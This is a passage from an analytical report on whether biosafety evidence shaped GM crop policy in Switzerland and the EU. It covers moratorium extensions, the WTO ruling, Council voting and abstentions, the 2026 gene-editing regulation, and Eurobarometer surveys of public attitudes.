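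Neither of parliament's reasons contradicts the programme's findings. A country can accept that a crop is safe and still decide not to grow it, especially when its farmers expect no profit from it. The lower house's science committee wrote in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024) that the ban had so far had no discernible effect on the Swiss economy. After the previous extension, however, the United States and Canada argued at the World Trade Organization that the ban was protectionist and broke trade rules.

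The 2017 decision is harder to reconcile with the original idea of a pause for preparation. The government had proposed special zones for GM crops and detailed rules on coexistence. The zones resembled what the programme's economists had said could make GM crops profitable, so the research may well have influenced the proposal. Parliament clearly rejected it and extended the ban instead. It also deleted an instruction, in force since the previous extension, that the government draw up coexistence rules during the ban. By refusing the rules, Parliament helped create one of the gaps in the law that the government said in 2020 made it hard to permit GM crops.

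Public opposition had by then become a regular argument for the ban, but the government offered little evidence of it. In 2021 the government wrote that people's perception of the risks had not changed since 2016, citing in a footnote a survey from 2015 and the 2019 results of Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates.

The government also consulted cantons, parties and organisations before the 2021 proposal. Of the 116 that took part, 80% supported an extension and 11% opposed it. All 25 cantons that replied were in favour, as were six of eight parties. Because these replies came from organised groups, they are weaker evidence of what ordinary voters wanted.

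The scientific bodies were divided. The biosafety committee and Agroscope, the federal farm research station, opposed the extension, while the federal ethics committee and an institute for organic farming supported it. The Science Foundation, which had run NRP 59 to inform this decision, took no position on the ban, and neither did the universities or the scientific academies. They said the decision was not based on scientific criteria.

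### New techniques and a new question

The one scientific reason the government gave in 2021 concerned a different technology, gene editing. It said there was too little data to assess the risks conclusively. Breeders had begun using gene editing, often with a tool called CRISPR, to change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, usually without adding a gene from another species. These changes can be impossible to distinguish from natural mutations. The government considered gene editing to be genetic engineering under Swiss law, so the ban applied to it.

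NRP 59 could not have supplied that data because its projects had ended before researchers showed, in 2012, how to reprogramme CRISPR. Asking for new data was reasonable, but it did not justify continuing the ban on the older kinds of GM crop that the programme had studied.

The two chambers of parliament disagreed about whether the ban should cover gene-edited plants that contain no foreign genes. They compromised by extending it for all GM plants until the end of 2025 and telling the government to draft risk-based approval rules for some edited plants by mid-2024. The government missed that deadline because it wanted to study the EU's plans first. In September 2024 it decided to write a separate law, which it promised to send to parliament in early 2026.

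The lower house's science committee responded by voting 17 to 6, with one abstention, to propose a two-year extension, to the end of 2027. Its counterpart in the upper house agreed by 11 to 1. The committee did not hold a consultation, partly because everybody's position was already known. The full lower house then voted 153 to 42 for a proposal that ran until the end of 2030, according to Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster. Parliament completed the extension in June 2025.

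The government had opened a consultation on its draft that April. The first listed aim of the Bundesrat's *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien* is to protect people, animals and the environment from abuses of the new techniques. According to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*, every edited plant would need an environmental risk assessment, carried out in Switzerland or abroad, and consumers would have to be able to recognise the products. The EU's new regulation, which the European Parliament approved on 17 June 2026, exempts some edited plants from that assessment.

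Hardly anyone who commented on the draft seemed happy with it:

- The group that had called NRP 59's final report biased, now named Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei, wanted edited plants to stay under the existing gene technology law. In Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei's *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025), it accused the government of undermining the precautionary principle and opening loopholes in risk assessment.
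- The biosafety committee, EFBS in German, wanted Switzerland to follow the EU and feared that the law would make nothing easier in practice.
- The industry association behind scienceindustries' *Nach Verabschiedung der EU-Regeln für neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026) said the conditions would in effect make it impossible to grow or import the plants at all.

In mid-June 2026 the law was still in preparation, two years after parliament's original deadline. Both sides called for action after the EU vote, but Schuller found that they disagreed in much the same ways as before, in the article *Gentech* in the farming newspaper BauernZeitung.

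Isliker, Fischer and Hettich (2026), lawyers at the University of St. Gallen, think the whole ban should be reconsidered, including for older kinds of GM crop. Swiss law requires such a restriction to be proportionate to its purpose. In *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel*, they cite NRP 59 and the European Commission's 2010 book, and argue that the moratorium is no longer a proportionate way to protect health or the environment. That seems right if safety is the purpose, but a defender of the ban could answer that its purpose is to keep Swiss farming GM-free, which it plainly achieves. They wrote the paper within NRP 84, a newer national research programme on plant breeding, so Switzerland is again funding research on these crops while banning farmers from growing them.

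Opponents of new genomic techniques also sought a popular vote. The petition form of the Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative (2025), or food protection initiative, proposes a constitutional amendment that would define organisms made with these techniques as GMOs. This would have made it much harder for Parliament to treat them differently from other GMOs. Campaigners submitted their signatures on 27 February 2026 and said that 104,015 were certified. The Federal Chancellery, which checks the signatures, counted about 98,200 and expected 96,400 to be valid, 3,600 short of the 100,000 required.

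The count was close enough to require a recount, and the initiative failed. Lercher's *Plötzlich fehlen 5000 Unterschriften* reports the campaigners' claim that a survey of 240 municipalities showed at least 5,000 certified signatures had gone missing. If so, they would have been enough to force a vote. The campaigners' chairman, Martin Graf, had earlier blamed a verification firm for mixing up the lists with those of other campaigns, but did not know whether this was deliberate, according to World Radio Switzerland's *GMO initiative goes to signature recount*. The campaigners filed a legal complaint, Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails* (2026) reports. Edited crops remain under the ban until parliament passes the separate law or lets the moratorium expire.

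## What approvals, votes and laws show about the use of the evidence

Swiss politicians could say openly that they were extending their ban for reasons other than safety, but until 2015 EU governments could ban an approved GM crop only by claiming that it posed a risk. If biosafety research guided the EU's decisions, it should therefore have affected how governments voted and the laws they passed, but there is little sign that it did. Governments almost never produced a majority for approving crops that the EU's scientists had judged safe, and the law became stricter while the research was mostly reassuring. The EU relaxed its rules in 2026, but only for gene-edited and similar plants, and most of the earlier research had been on other crops.

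### Stricter laws after reassuring research

When the Commission announced in October 2001 that 81 projects had found no new risks from GM crops, the EU was already rewriting its law. Parliament and the Council had adopted a new directive that March, and the Commission had proposed two regulations in July. Together they replaced most of the system under which the halt began:

| Law | Main additions |
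|---|---|
| Directive 2001/18/EC, in effect from October 2002 | Assessors must consider indirect, delayed and long-term effects; companies must monitor crops after approval; consents last at most ten years; the public can comment |
| Regulation 1829/2003, in effect from April 2004 | EFSA assesses GM food and feed for the whole EU; feed needs approval and a label too; food needs a label even if no altered DNA or protein remains in it |
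| Regulation 1830/2003, in effect from April 2004 | Each business must tell the next one in writing that a product is GM, and keep the records for five years |

The change in labelling rules had little to do with measured risk. Oil refined from GM soya can be chemically identical to ordinary soya oil, and before 2004 it needed no label. The new label cannot protect health if the two oils are the same, but shoppers can learn from it how the crop was bred. Regulation 1829/2003 also abolished the simplified procedure for "substantially equivalent" foods, which companies had used for GM rape oil in 1999.

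The main changes to the rules were meant mainly to win over the governments that were blocking approvals, and none dropped a requirement because researchers had found it unnecessary. Still, stricter rules did not necessarily contradict the research. The Commission had partly credited regulation for the crops' safety, and monitoring is a sensible way to look for effects that short experiments miss.

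### What the WTO panel decided

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The halt was reportedly costing American maize growers about $300 million a year in lost exports, according to Hanrahan (2007), an analyst for the US Congress. A WTO panel published its ruling on 29 September 2006. It judged the EU under the SPS Agreement, a WTO treaty on measures to protect human, animal and plant health. The WTO (2006) summarised the findings as follows:

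- The EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which caused "undue delays" in its approval procedures.
- There had also been undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications that the three countries complained about.
- None of the national safeguard bans rested on a proper risk assessment, so the panel could presume that the governments lacked sufficient scientific evidence for them.
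- The EU had not broken the other rules that the complainants cited against the moratorium and the individual delays.

The panel's dates cover a shorter period than the halt itself, partly because the panel counted only up to the month it was created. The EU had denied that there was any moratorium.

*WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007), an analysis for the UN's trade and development body, explains two possible excuses for the delay that the EU offered in its defence. One was that the existing law was inadequate and better rules were on the way. The panel answered that the EU could have approved crops with conditions, such as labelling and traceability. The other was that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that a government may take the time it reasonably needs to check a product, but held that incomplete science does not prevent it from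 reaching a decision. Unlimited precaution, it wrote, would "swallow the discipline". The EU had therefore broken the rules by failing to decide, though it did not have to approve every crop.

The WTO panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. The complainants had not asked it to rule on that or on whether the EU could require approval for GM crops, as International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Peter Van den Bossche on Biotech* (2006) points out. The panel avoided deciding whether the moratorium had a scientific basis. It classed the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure rather than a health measure that needed its own risk assessment, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. In its full report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel declined to say whether the precautionary principle was part of general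 international law.

Scientific evidence had its clearest legal effect on the safeguard bans. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had nine of them, according to the Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*. The SPS Agreement allows provisional bans when there is too little evidence to assess a risk. The WTO panel found no sign of such a shortage, because the EU's scientific committees had already assessed these crops and looked at the governments' objections.

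The WTO ruling did not make governments lift their bans. In June 2005, before the ruling, the environment ministers had rejected, by a qualified majority, eight Commission proposals to end national bans. In December 2006, four weeks after the WTO adopted the ruling, they voted to let Austria keep two of its bans. The moratorium had ended in 2004, so the panel's recommendation on it applied only "if, and to the extent that" the moratorium still existed. Canada and Argentina eventually settled for regular talks with the EU. The ruling probably made another general halt less likely, but it did little to persuade governments to accept the crops.

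### How an abstention blocks a decision

The 2003 rules kept the old decision procedure. Governments voted in a committee and then at a higher level, at first in the Council and later in an appeal committee. If they were still undecided, the Commission made the decision.

Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015), in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*, collected the results of 61 votes in the committee and 57 at the higher level, from December 2003 to early 2015. They found only one qualified majority in favour, in the committee. That vote concerned a rice called LLRICE601 and was probably not about approving it. American exporters had shipped traces of the rice to Europe without permission, and in 2010 the EU was replacing its emergency checks with random testing. If the vote was on that change, it would explain why no government voted against.

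The vote on renewing the approval of soybean 40-3-2 is more typical. This was Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybean, which the EU had been importing since 1996. Each government's vote had a weight, from 3 for Malta to 29 for the largest countries:

| Soybean 40-3-2, higher-level vote | Weighted votes |
|---|---|
| In favour | 181 |
| Against | 80 |
| Abstained or did not vote | 84 |
| Needed to approve or reject | 255 |

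The soybean received more than twice as many votes in favour as against, but was still 74 short of approval. Governments with 84 votes abstained, and those votes would have been enough to approve it. An abstention can therefore block approval just as a vote against does, but it does not help to reject a crop. The 80 votes against the soybean were 175 short of rejecting it. The decision returned to the Commission, which renewed the approval.

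This arrangement suits a government whose voters dislike GM food but whose livestock farmers need cheap soya. If its minister abstains, the government can say it did not support the crop, and farmers still get the feed. A vote doesn't show a minister's motives, but this incentive is a plausible reason for so many abstentions.

In February 2017 the Commission proposed new voting rules that would have ignored abstentions in the appeal committee. That might not have helped much, because if the EU had counted only the votes cast on the soybean, 69% would have been in favour, below the 74% then required. Large countries also became more powerful in November 2014, when the EU replaced the old voting weights. Approval now needs 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. When Smart and colleagues were writing, Germany, France and Italy together had almost 41% of the population,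 so they could block an approval with any one other country.

### What the votes depended on

Smart and colleagues tested whether governments responded to differences between crops. They built a statistical model to predict "yes" votes, first from the country alone, then also from the year, the kind of plant, its new trait, its intended use and where the developer was based. For the higher-level votes, the country alone gave a score of 0.44 on a measure of fit where 0 means the model explains nothing. Adding the other factors raised the score only to 0.47. Austria voted against every time, and the Netherlands supported every application at the higher level. The odds of a "yes" vote rose by about 13% a year, but not enough to produce a majority.

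The study is good evidence that national positions were stable, but weaker evidence that governments ignored science. EFSA had given a favourable opinion on the crops before the votes, so the data included no crops with bad safety findings for comparison. A government that sincerely distrusted EFSA's methods would also have voted the same way each time.

Smart and colleagues' claim that a crop's use made no apparent difference is also too strong. In their own results for the committee, the odds of a "yes" were about a sixth as high for applications to grow a crop in Europe as for applications to sell it as food or feed. The estimate is rough because few applications were for cultivation, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

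Mühlböck and Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, found that countries' votes varied with how much the public feared GMOs, how many people worked in farming, how much of the farmland was organic, and the minister's party family. Countries with many organic farmers may also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that organic farmers changed the votes. But it fits the broader finding of Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2017), in *Government responsiveness in the European Union*, that governments follow opinion at home when they vote on EU laws in the Council. None of these studies suggests that a new research review would have changed many votes.

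A lack of majorities did not stop approvals, but it probably slowed them. *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops*, by the same economists as the voting study, reports that an EU approval took 1,763 days on average, almost five years, from 1996 to 2015, and that the time fell before levelling off. The American average after 1998 was 2,467 days. These figures are useful for following each system over time, but they cannot show which is faster, because the American count starts with field trials and the European one starts when the company applies for approval, often after years of trials.

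### Imports yes, planting no

By 2015 the EU had approved 61 GM crops for import and processing but, according to Smart and colleagues, had only one approved for cultivation. American farmers could choose from 115 GM crops.

Some extra caution about planting is reasonable. Imported grain that goes into animal feed raises few questions about pollen, wild relatives or butterflies, while a growing crop raises all of them. But the EU also held back crops for which EFSA had considered those questions and given a favourable opinion. Three crops show what happened to applications for cultivation:

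- **MON 810.** This Bt maize, approved in 1998, is the one that Spanish farmers still grow. Its approval came up for renewal in 2007, and for years farmers could keep planting it only because the Commission had not decided.
- **Amflora.** BASF, a German chemical company, developed this potato to make starch for industry. It waited 13 years for approval, according to Policy Options, a Canadian magazine. The Commission approved it in 2010 without a majority of governments, and two years later BASF announced that it was moving its plant science division to the United States. In 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had not put its revised draft back to the governments' committees.
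- **Maize 1507.** In February 2014 nineteen governments opposed growing this Bt maize and five supported it. That was still not a qualified majority against, so the Commission could have approved it, but it did not.

Votes on maize 1507 show the difference between planting and importing a GM crop. The committee gave it 91 votes in one ballot and 183 in a later one, and each required 255 for approval. Smart and colleagues do not label the ballots by purpose, but the lower figure almost certainly comes from the vote on planting. Support was higher in the second vote although the maize had not become safer. Europe's livestock industry depends on imported feed, so blocking imports would have cost its farmers money immediately. Most farmers managed without GM seed, so governments could refuse planting with less economic harm.

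### The freedom to say no for other reasons

In March 2015 the EU stopped requiring governments to argue that a crop was risky in order to keep it out of their fields. Under Directive 2015/412, a country can ask a company to exclude that country from its application to grow a crop. If the company refuses, the country can impose a ban on grounds such as land use, farm policy, economic effects or public order. Its reasons must not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk, so it has to leave the question of safety to EFSA.

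By that October, seventeen countries had asked for exclusions, as had Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. The companies did not object. The Netherlands was among the seventeen, although it had voted for every application at the higher level. Nearly all those votes were about imports, so its request was less inconsistent than it looks.

The Commission hoped that governments allowed to reject GM crops at home would stop blocking their approval for other countries. Smart and colleagues doubted it, because at least two of Germany, France and Italy would have had to support cultivation elsewhere while rejecting it at home. They were probably right, as the EU approved no new GM crop for planting in the following decade. Parliament rejected a similar scheme for imports.

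Even so, the 2015 law let governments be more honest than the safeguard bans had, because a government that disliked GM farming no longer had to find a new study to justify a decision it had already made. But the law also removed one of the few points at which risk research could have forced a government to change its policy.

### Gene editing under the old law

Gene editing brought the next big change. The 2001 Directive had kept the old exemption for plants altered with radiation or chemicals, and it was unclear whether the exemption also covered gene-edited plants.

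The Confédération paysanne, the French farmers' union whose members had destroyed GM trials, brought a case with other groups. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption in the 2001 Directive did not cover techniques that appeared, or were mostly developed, after the EU adopted the Directive. The Court reasoned that the exemption was meant for older methods with a long safety record. As a result, two plants with the same mutation could fall under different laws, depending on whether a breeder had used radiation or gene editing.

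The Court was interpreting existing law, so its ruling was not a finding that edited plants were dangerous. In 2019 the governments asked the Commission to study the matter. In 2021 the Commission concluded that the GMO law was unsuitable for some of these plants, and in July 2023 it proposed a new law.

### The two categories of 2026

Parliament and the Council completed the law on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop anyway. It divides the plants into two categories:

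| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with changes that could also occur in nature or through conventional breeding | All other plants made with these techniques |
| Before sale | Officials check that the plant fits the category; there is no GMO risk assessment | Risk assessment and authorisation under GMO law, with adjusted data requirements |
| Labels | On seed | On seed, food and feed |
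| National bans on growing under GMO law | Not available | Available |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

In category 1 plants made by targeted mutagenesis, each change may insert or replace up to 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, or delete any number. A protein-coding stretch of DNA may contain no more than three such changes. The whole plant may have up to 20 changes per copy of its genome, so bread wheat, with six copies, could have 120. Cisgenic plants qualify for category 1 if the inserted DNA does not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, or if the resulting combination already exists in plants that breeders can use.

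These limits apply to the amount of DNA changed, which does not determine how much the plant changes. Altering one DNA letter can have a large effect, and a long deletion may have none. The limits make sense as a description of what ordinary breeding can produce, but they do not guarantee that a plant is harmless. General food law still applies, and a category 1 food with a significantly changed composition would need a separate assessment as a novel food.

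Herbicide tolerance and the production of a known insecticidal substance each exclude a plant from category 1, however small the edit. Lawmakers worried that herbicide-tolerant plants could lead to resistant weeds or more spraying, and that insecticidal plants could harm pollinators. European biosafety researchers had studied these two traits more than any others.

The exclusion of herbicide tolerance fits the British farm-scale trials fairly well, because they found fewer weeds and butterflies in two herbicide-tolerant crops. Excluding insecticidal plants fits the field research less well, since researchers had found few harmful effects of Bt maize on insects other than the target pests. However, Event 176 is a good reason to test each new toxin. According to the preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can cause problems "regardless of the breeding technique", but the regulation does not cover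 conventionally bred ones.

The regulation has been law since 16 July 2026, but breeders cannot use the new categories until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. The Commission was still collecting comments on the detailed rules in September 2026.

### Evidence, competitiveness or climate?

Safety evidence contributed to the new law. In a 2021 study, the Commission called the old requirements disproportionate for these plants, partly because of the existing evidence on their safety. The rule excluding plants with rearranged genes from category 1 comes from EFSA, which had found that such plants could pose new hazards. The law's basic test, whether a plant is equivalent to a conventionally bred one, resembles the comparison the Commission had been making in its research reviews since 2001.

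Research from the years of the halt also had an indirect influence through its detection methods. The European Network of GMO Laboratories, which used methods from those early projects, reported in 2023 that no test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA, so inspectors would have struggled to enforce labelling. This was a strong practical argument for change that did not depend on what was known about the plants' safety.

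But the regulation's supporters mostly talked about other things. The preamble mentions climate change, pests, yields, food security and Europe's "strategic autonomy". The European Parliament's announcement, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), highlighted competitiveness and less dependence on imports. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes one supporter as saying "we have chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security".

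The treatment of older GM crops is the best clue that accumulated safety evidence was not enough to change the law. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with stay under the old law because they "might bear specific risks associated to the transgene", and the new law's preamble adds that nothing suggests the rules for them need changing. If the evidence had been enough, these crops should have benefited first. Scientists had far more evidence about them than about newer ones, including decades of commercial growing, and in 2010 the Commission itself had said that no scientific evidence linked GMOs to higher risks.

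Competitiveness cannot fully explain the change either, because the EU refused an easier route for herbicide-tolerant plants, which would have benefited seed companies. Most likely, politicians wanted the change because of climate, competition and the difficulty of enforcing the old law, while safety evidence made it defensible and helped set its limits. Gene editing also let them relax the rules without reviving the dispute over genes from other species.

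### The case for letting politics decide

Defenders of the EU's approach argue that experts can estimate how likely a crop is to cause harm, but cannot decide how much risk is worth taking or what farming should look like. They therefore do not see the whole record as a failure to listen to scientists. People may object to patents on seed, to large-scale farming or to having a choice made for them, and feeding trials would not resolve those objections. EU food law allows the Commission to consider "other legitimate factors" besides EFSA's opinion.

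A group of academics defended the EU on related grounds in an *Amicus Curiae Submission* (2004) to the WTO panel. They argued that nobody can call a delay undue without comparing it with how others regulate. They also pointed to failures in the United States such as StarLink, a Bt maize approved only for animal feed and industrial use that turned up in taco shells in 2000. StarLink is a fair example of a regulator making a rule that farmers and grain traders could not keep, but it is a weaker defence of delaying crops that the EU's own committees had cleared for the uses in question.

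The defenders are right that a democracy may refuse a safe product, as governments do with other things. The cost of refusing GM seed fell mainly on Europe's farmers and seed companies, though exporters abroad also lost sales. But this argument supports the 2015 opt-out much better than it supports the halt or the safeguard bans. During the halt and the bans, governments claimed to be acting on risk, so companies kept paying for studies that could not address the real objection.

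This record supports the voting system least of all. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017) write in *Complex EU system leads to undemocratic GMO approval process* that the Commission has always authorised GMOs without the Council's support, which they call a serious threat to democratic accountability. If values should outweigh measured risk, elected ministers ought to say which values and vote accordingly, because abstaining leaves the decision to officials whom voters cannot remove.

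## What Europeans told pollsters about GM food

Ministers who refused to support GM crops usually represented voters who disliked the crops. In the fifteen countries that belonged to the EU when the halt began, an average of 50% of people with an opinion wanted GM food to be encouraged in 1996, compared with 28% in 2010. Support fell before the Commission's first research review came out in 2001, rose slightly in 2002, and then fell further. The research therefore had no visible effect on acceptance, though it is impossible to know what people would have thought without it.

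### Five surveys, more than one question

These figures come from the Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular opinion survey. In each country, interviewers visited about a thousand randomly chosen people aged 15 or over. Five of the surveys on biotechnology are useful here:

| Survey | Countries | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 15 EU members, Norway, Switzerland | Before the halt |
| 1999 | 15 EU members (16,082 people), Norway | First full year of the halt |
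| 2002 | 15 EU members | During the halt, a year after the first research review |
| 2005 | 25 EU members | The year after the halt ended |
| 2010 | 27 EU members, Croatia, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey (30,800 people in all) | Months before the second research review |

In 1999, interviewers described seven uses of biotechnology and asked whether each was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged (Gaskell 2000, *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*). They described GM food as "using modern biotechnology in the production of foods", for example to add protein, make food keep longer or change its taste.

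By 2005 the wording had changed. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), a report by Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, and colleagues, includes the 2010 questionnaire. Interviewers spoke of plants and micro-organisms "changed by altering their genes" and gave disease resistance, better quality and faster growth as examples. People then agreed or disagreed with ten statements. The last, "The development of GM food should be encouraged", came shortly after statements that GM food is "fundamentally unnatural" and "makes you feel uneasy". That order may have made some people less likely to agree with the last one.

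Only half of the 2010 sample, about 500 people per country, answered these questions. A national figure could therefore easily be wrong by four or five percentage points in either direction, so small changes between surveys mean little.

### Who counts as a supporter

For 1996 and 1999, Gaskell did not simply count the people who wanted GM food to be encouraged. He reduced each of the four answers to yes or no, which gives sixteen possible combinations. Only three were common:

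- Supporters found GM food useful, acceptable and worth encouraging, and did not think it risky.
- Risk-tolerant supporters gave the same answers except that they did think it risky.
- Opponents found it risky, useless and unacceptable, and did not want it encouraged.

He called these three groups together the "decided public" and calculated his main percentages from them alone. He left out anyone who had skipped a question or given one of the rarer combinations. The percentages look very different when everybody is included:

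| GM food | 1996, decided public | 1999, decided public | 1996, everyone | 1999, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 31% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | 30% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Opponents | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
| All others | – | – | 48% | 55% |

In 1999, opponents became a majority of Europeans who had a clear position on GM food, but they were still less than a quarter of everyone interviewed. The two kinds of support together fell by 11 percentage points, while opposition rose by only 4 and the group without a clear position grew by 7. Many Europeans seem to have become less sure about GM food without turning firmly against it. Gaskell was open about his method, but a headline saying that most Europeans opposed GM food would have been misleading.

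The method also changes the figures for individual countries. In 1999, 47% of Britain's decided public supported GM food in one way or the other. The British figure was 37% when the researchers instead counted everyone who answered the question about encouragement.

In 2010, 23% of everyone asked wanted GM food encouraged, 61% did not and 16% did not know. Leaving out the "don't knows" makes less difference for that year, raising support to 27%. The text of the European Commission's report gives the 2010 figures for everyone asked as 27% in favour and 57% against, but the report's chart shows that these are the 2005 figures.

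### Down, slightly up, and down again

The same report follows one simpler measure through all five surveys, the share of people with an opinion who agreed that GM food should be encouraged. It gives no EU figure for the earlier years, so the first row here is a plain average of the fifteen older members:

| Support for GM food | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 countries | 50% | 39% | 42% | 32% | 28% |
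| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |

Support fell widely between 1996 and 1999, but it hardly changed in Denmark and Sweden and rose slightly in Austria, the three countries where it had been lowest.

Support recovered only weakly in 2002, rising by about one point when countries are weighted by population instead of counted equally. It rose strongly in Ireland, Britain and Portugal, did not change in France, and fell in Italy. In *Climate change for biotechnology?*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003) took the British figures as a sign that the public there was still open to persuasion. British support then dropped sharply again, but in 2010 it was the highest of all the countries.

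The Commission reacted more negatively to the 2002 results. It warned that citizens' "unjustified fears and prejudice" about biotechnology in farming and food were driving companies out of the EU, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. In the same survey, 44% of people expected biotechnology to improve their lives and 17% did not, so the fears, justified or not, did not extend to biotechnology in general.

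The drop between 2002 and 2005 is harder to interpret. Support in the Netherlands fell from 52% to 27% in three years, which is suspiciously fast, and the new wording may be partly responsible. The wording cannot explain the whole change, because support rose in Italy and stayed the same in Portugal. The trend from 2005 to 2010 is more reliable. Support across the EU fell from about 32% to 27% of those with an opinion over that period.

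Support also tended to be higher in countries where farmers grew GM crops, and lower in those with national bans. Romania and Hungary were exceptions. The report suggests a link between private attitudes and public policy. Governments may follow their voters, or people may reasonably conclude that a crop their government has banned is dangerous.

### Unsafe, unnatural and not much use

By 2010, 84% of people in the EU had heard of GM food, according to the European Commission's survey report, *Biotechnology* (2010). Most of them saw no benefit in it and thought it probably unsafe. GMWatch's *Europeans wary of GMO foods* reports that about 70% considered it fundamentally unnatural, nearly 60% did not think it safe for their family's health, and 58% did not think it safe for future generations.

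Supporters and opponents of GM food differed more in their beliefs about its safety than in their beliefs about its benefits, fairness or naturalness. One survey cannot show whether people opposed GM food because they thought it unsafe, since those who dislike it for other reasons may also be quicker to call it unsafe. The result therefore doesn't establish that better safety evidence would win people over. Gaskell's team suggested that either the public did not accept the EU's risk assessments as valid, or it had come to associate GM food with danger so firmly that official reassurance made no difference.

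The other half of the 2010 sample answered questions about apples with an added gene for disease resistance, which farmers would need to spray less. In one version the gene came from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal. In the other it came from a wild apple. These are the shares of everyone asked who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | Gene from another species | Gene from a wild apple |
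|---|---|---|
| It will harm the environment | 43% | 30% |
| It is fundamentally unnatural | 72% | 52% |
| It makes you feel uneasy | 58% | 40% |
| It should be encouraged | 29% | 46% |

Among people with an opinion, 55% wanted the apple with a wild-apple gene encouraged, and 33% wanted the one with a gene from another source encouraged. Both apples are genetically modified, so the source of the gene bothered many people more than the laboratory work itself. The EU's 2026 law makes a similar distinction by giving some cisgenic plants an easier route.

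People were much more favourable to medical uses than to GM food. The best evidence is from 1999, when they answered the same four questions about each use. Only 13% of the decided public opposed putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines such as insulin, compared with 53% for GM food. Nearly half thought the medicines risky but supported them anyway. The 2010 survey also found approval for gene therapy and stem cell research, but respondents could approve "as long as this is regulated by strict laws". They did not have that option for GM food, so the 2010 comparison is less reliable.

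Supporters of GM food also had doubts. In 1999, half of those who thought it useful and free of risk agreed that it threatened the natural order, and 31% said they dreaded the idea of it.

### Why support fell after 1996

Gaskell mentions several possible causes of the fall but does not test them against each other. Some fit the figures better than others.

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a brain disease that people can catch from infected beef. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance, the British government admitted that some people probably had caught it this way. Gaskell thinks this and other food scares made people more wary of what they ate, which would explain why they disliked GM food more than GM crops. But the poll figures count against BSE as the main cause of the growing opposition. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition among people who had made up their minds rose by 14 points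 for GM food and 13 for GM crops. If fear about what they ate had been the main cause, the gap should have been wider. Greece, where support fell furthest, was also far from the centre of the crisis. BSE more likely increased opposition indirectly, by teaching people to distrust officials who called a food safe.

American GM soya began arriving in Europe in 1996, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. The timing fits the fall in support well, and Gaskell considers the loss of choice the crucial concern. In British group discussions, people reacted to supermarkets' removal of GM ingredients by saying, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us." The supermarkets had mostly acted to keep up with competitors, but shoppers took the removal as confirmation that something had been wrong. Support did not recover after the EU made labels compulsory in 2004, as it should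 have if the missing label had been the main problem. Perhaps shops sold so few labelled products that people hardly noticed they now had a choice.

Uproar in the British press does not seem to have made much difference of its own to support for GM food, which fell by 15 points in both Britain and France and by slightly more in Belgium and Portugal. The announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997 filled newspapers around the world, and Gaskell describes how British coverage went within a day from celebrating a world first to "Hitler's dream". Dolly was not GM food, though people may have connected the two. British papers also gave enormous attention to Pusztai's potatoes in early 1999.

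Greece is the best case for the explanation that campaigns turned people against GM food. An intensive national campaign led to supermarket boycotts of GM food, and support fell from 49% to 21%, by far the largest drop in the EU. The campaign may also have succeeded because Greeks were already receptive to it.

Across the seven applications in the 1999 survey, the less useful people found one, the riskier and less acceptable they thought it. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers, and shoppers who already had plenty of food saw no reason to accept even a small risk. This lack of benefit convincingly explains why support was low, but it doesn't explain well why support fell, because GM food had been no more useful to shoppers in 1996.

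The soya shipments most likely gave people who already distrusted food regulators a reason to care about GM crops, and campaigners and newspapers kept public attention on the subject. Two surveys three years apart are not enough to prove this, or to show whether governments blocked approvals because opinion had turned against GM food or whether the blocking contributed to that change.

### What shoppers said and what they bought

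People can tell an interviewer that GM food should not be encouraged without having to act on that opinion. CONSUMERCHOICE, an EU project that ran from 2006 to 2008, compared what people said about GM food with what they bought. Its partners included the industry association EuropaBio, the European consumers' organisation BEUC, and Gaskell's university.

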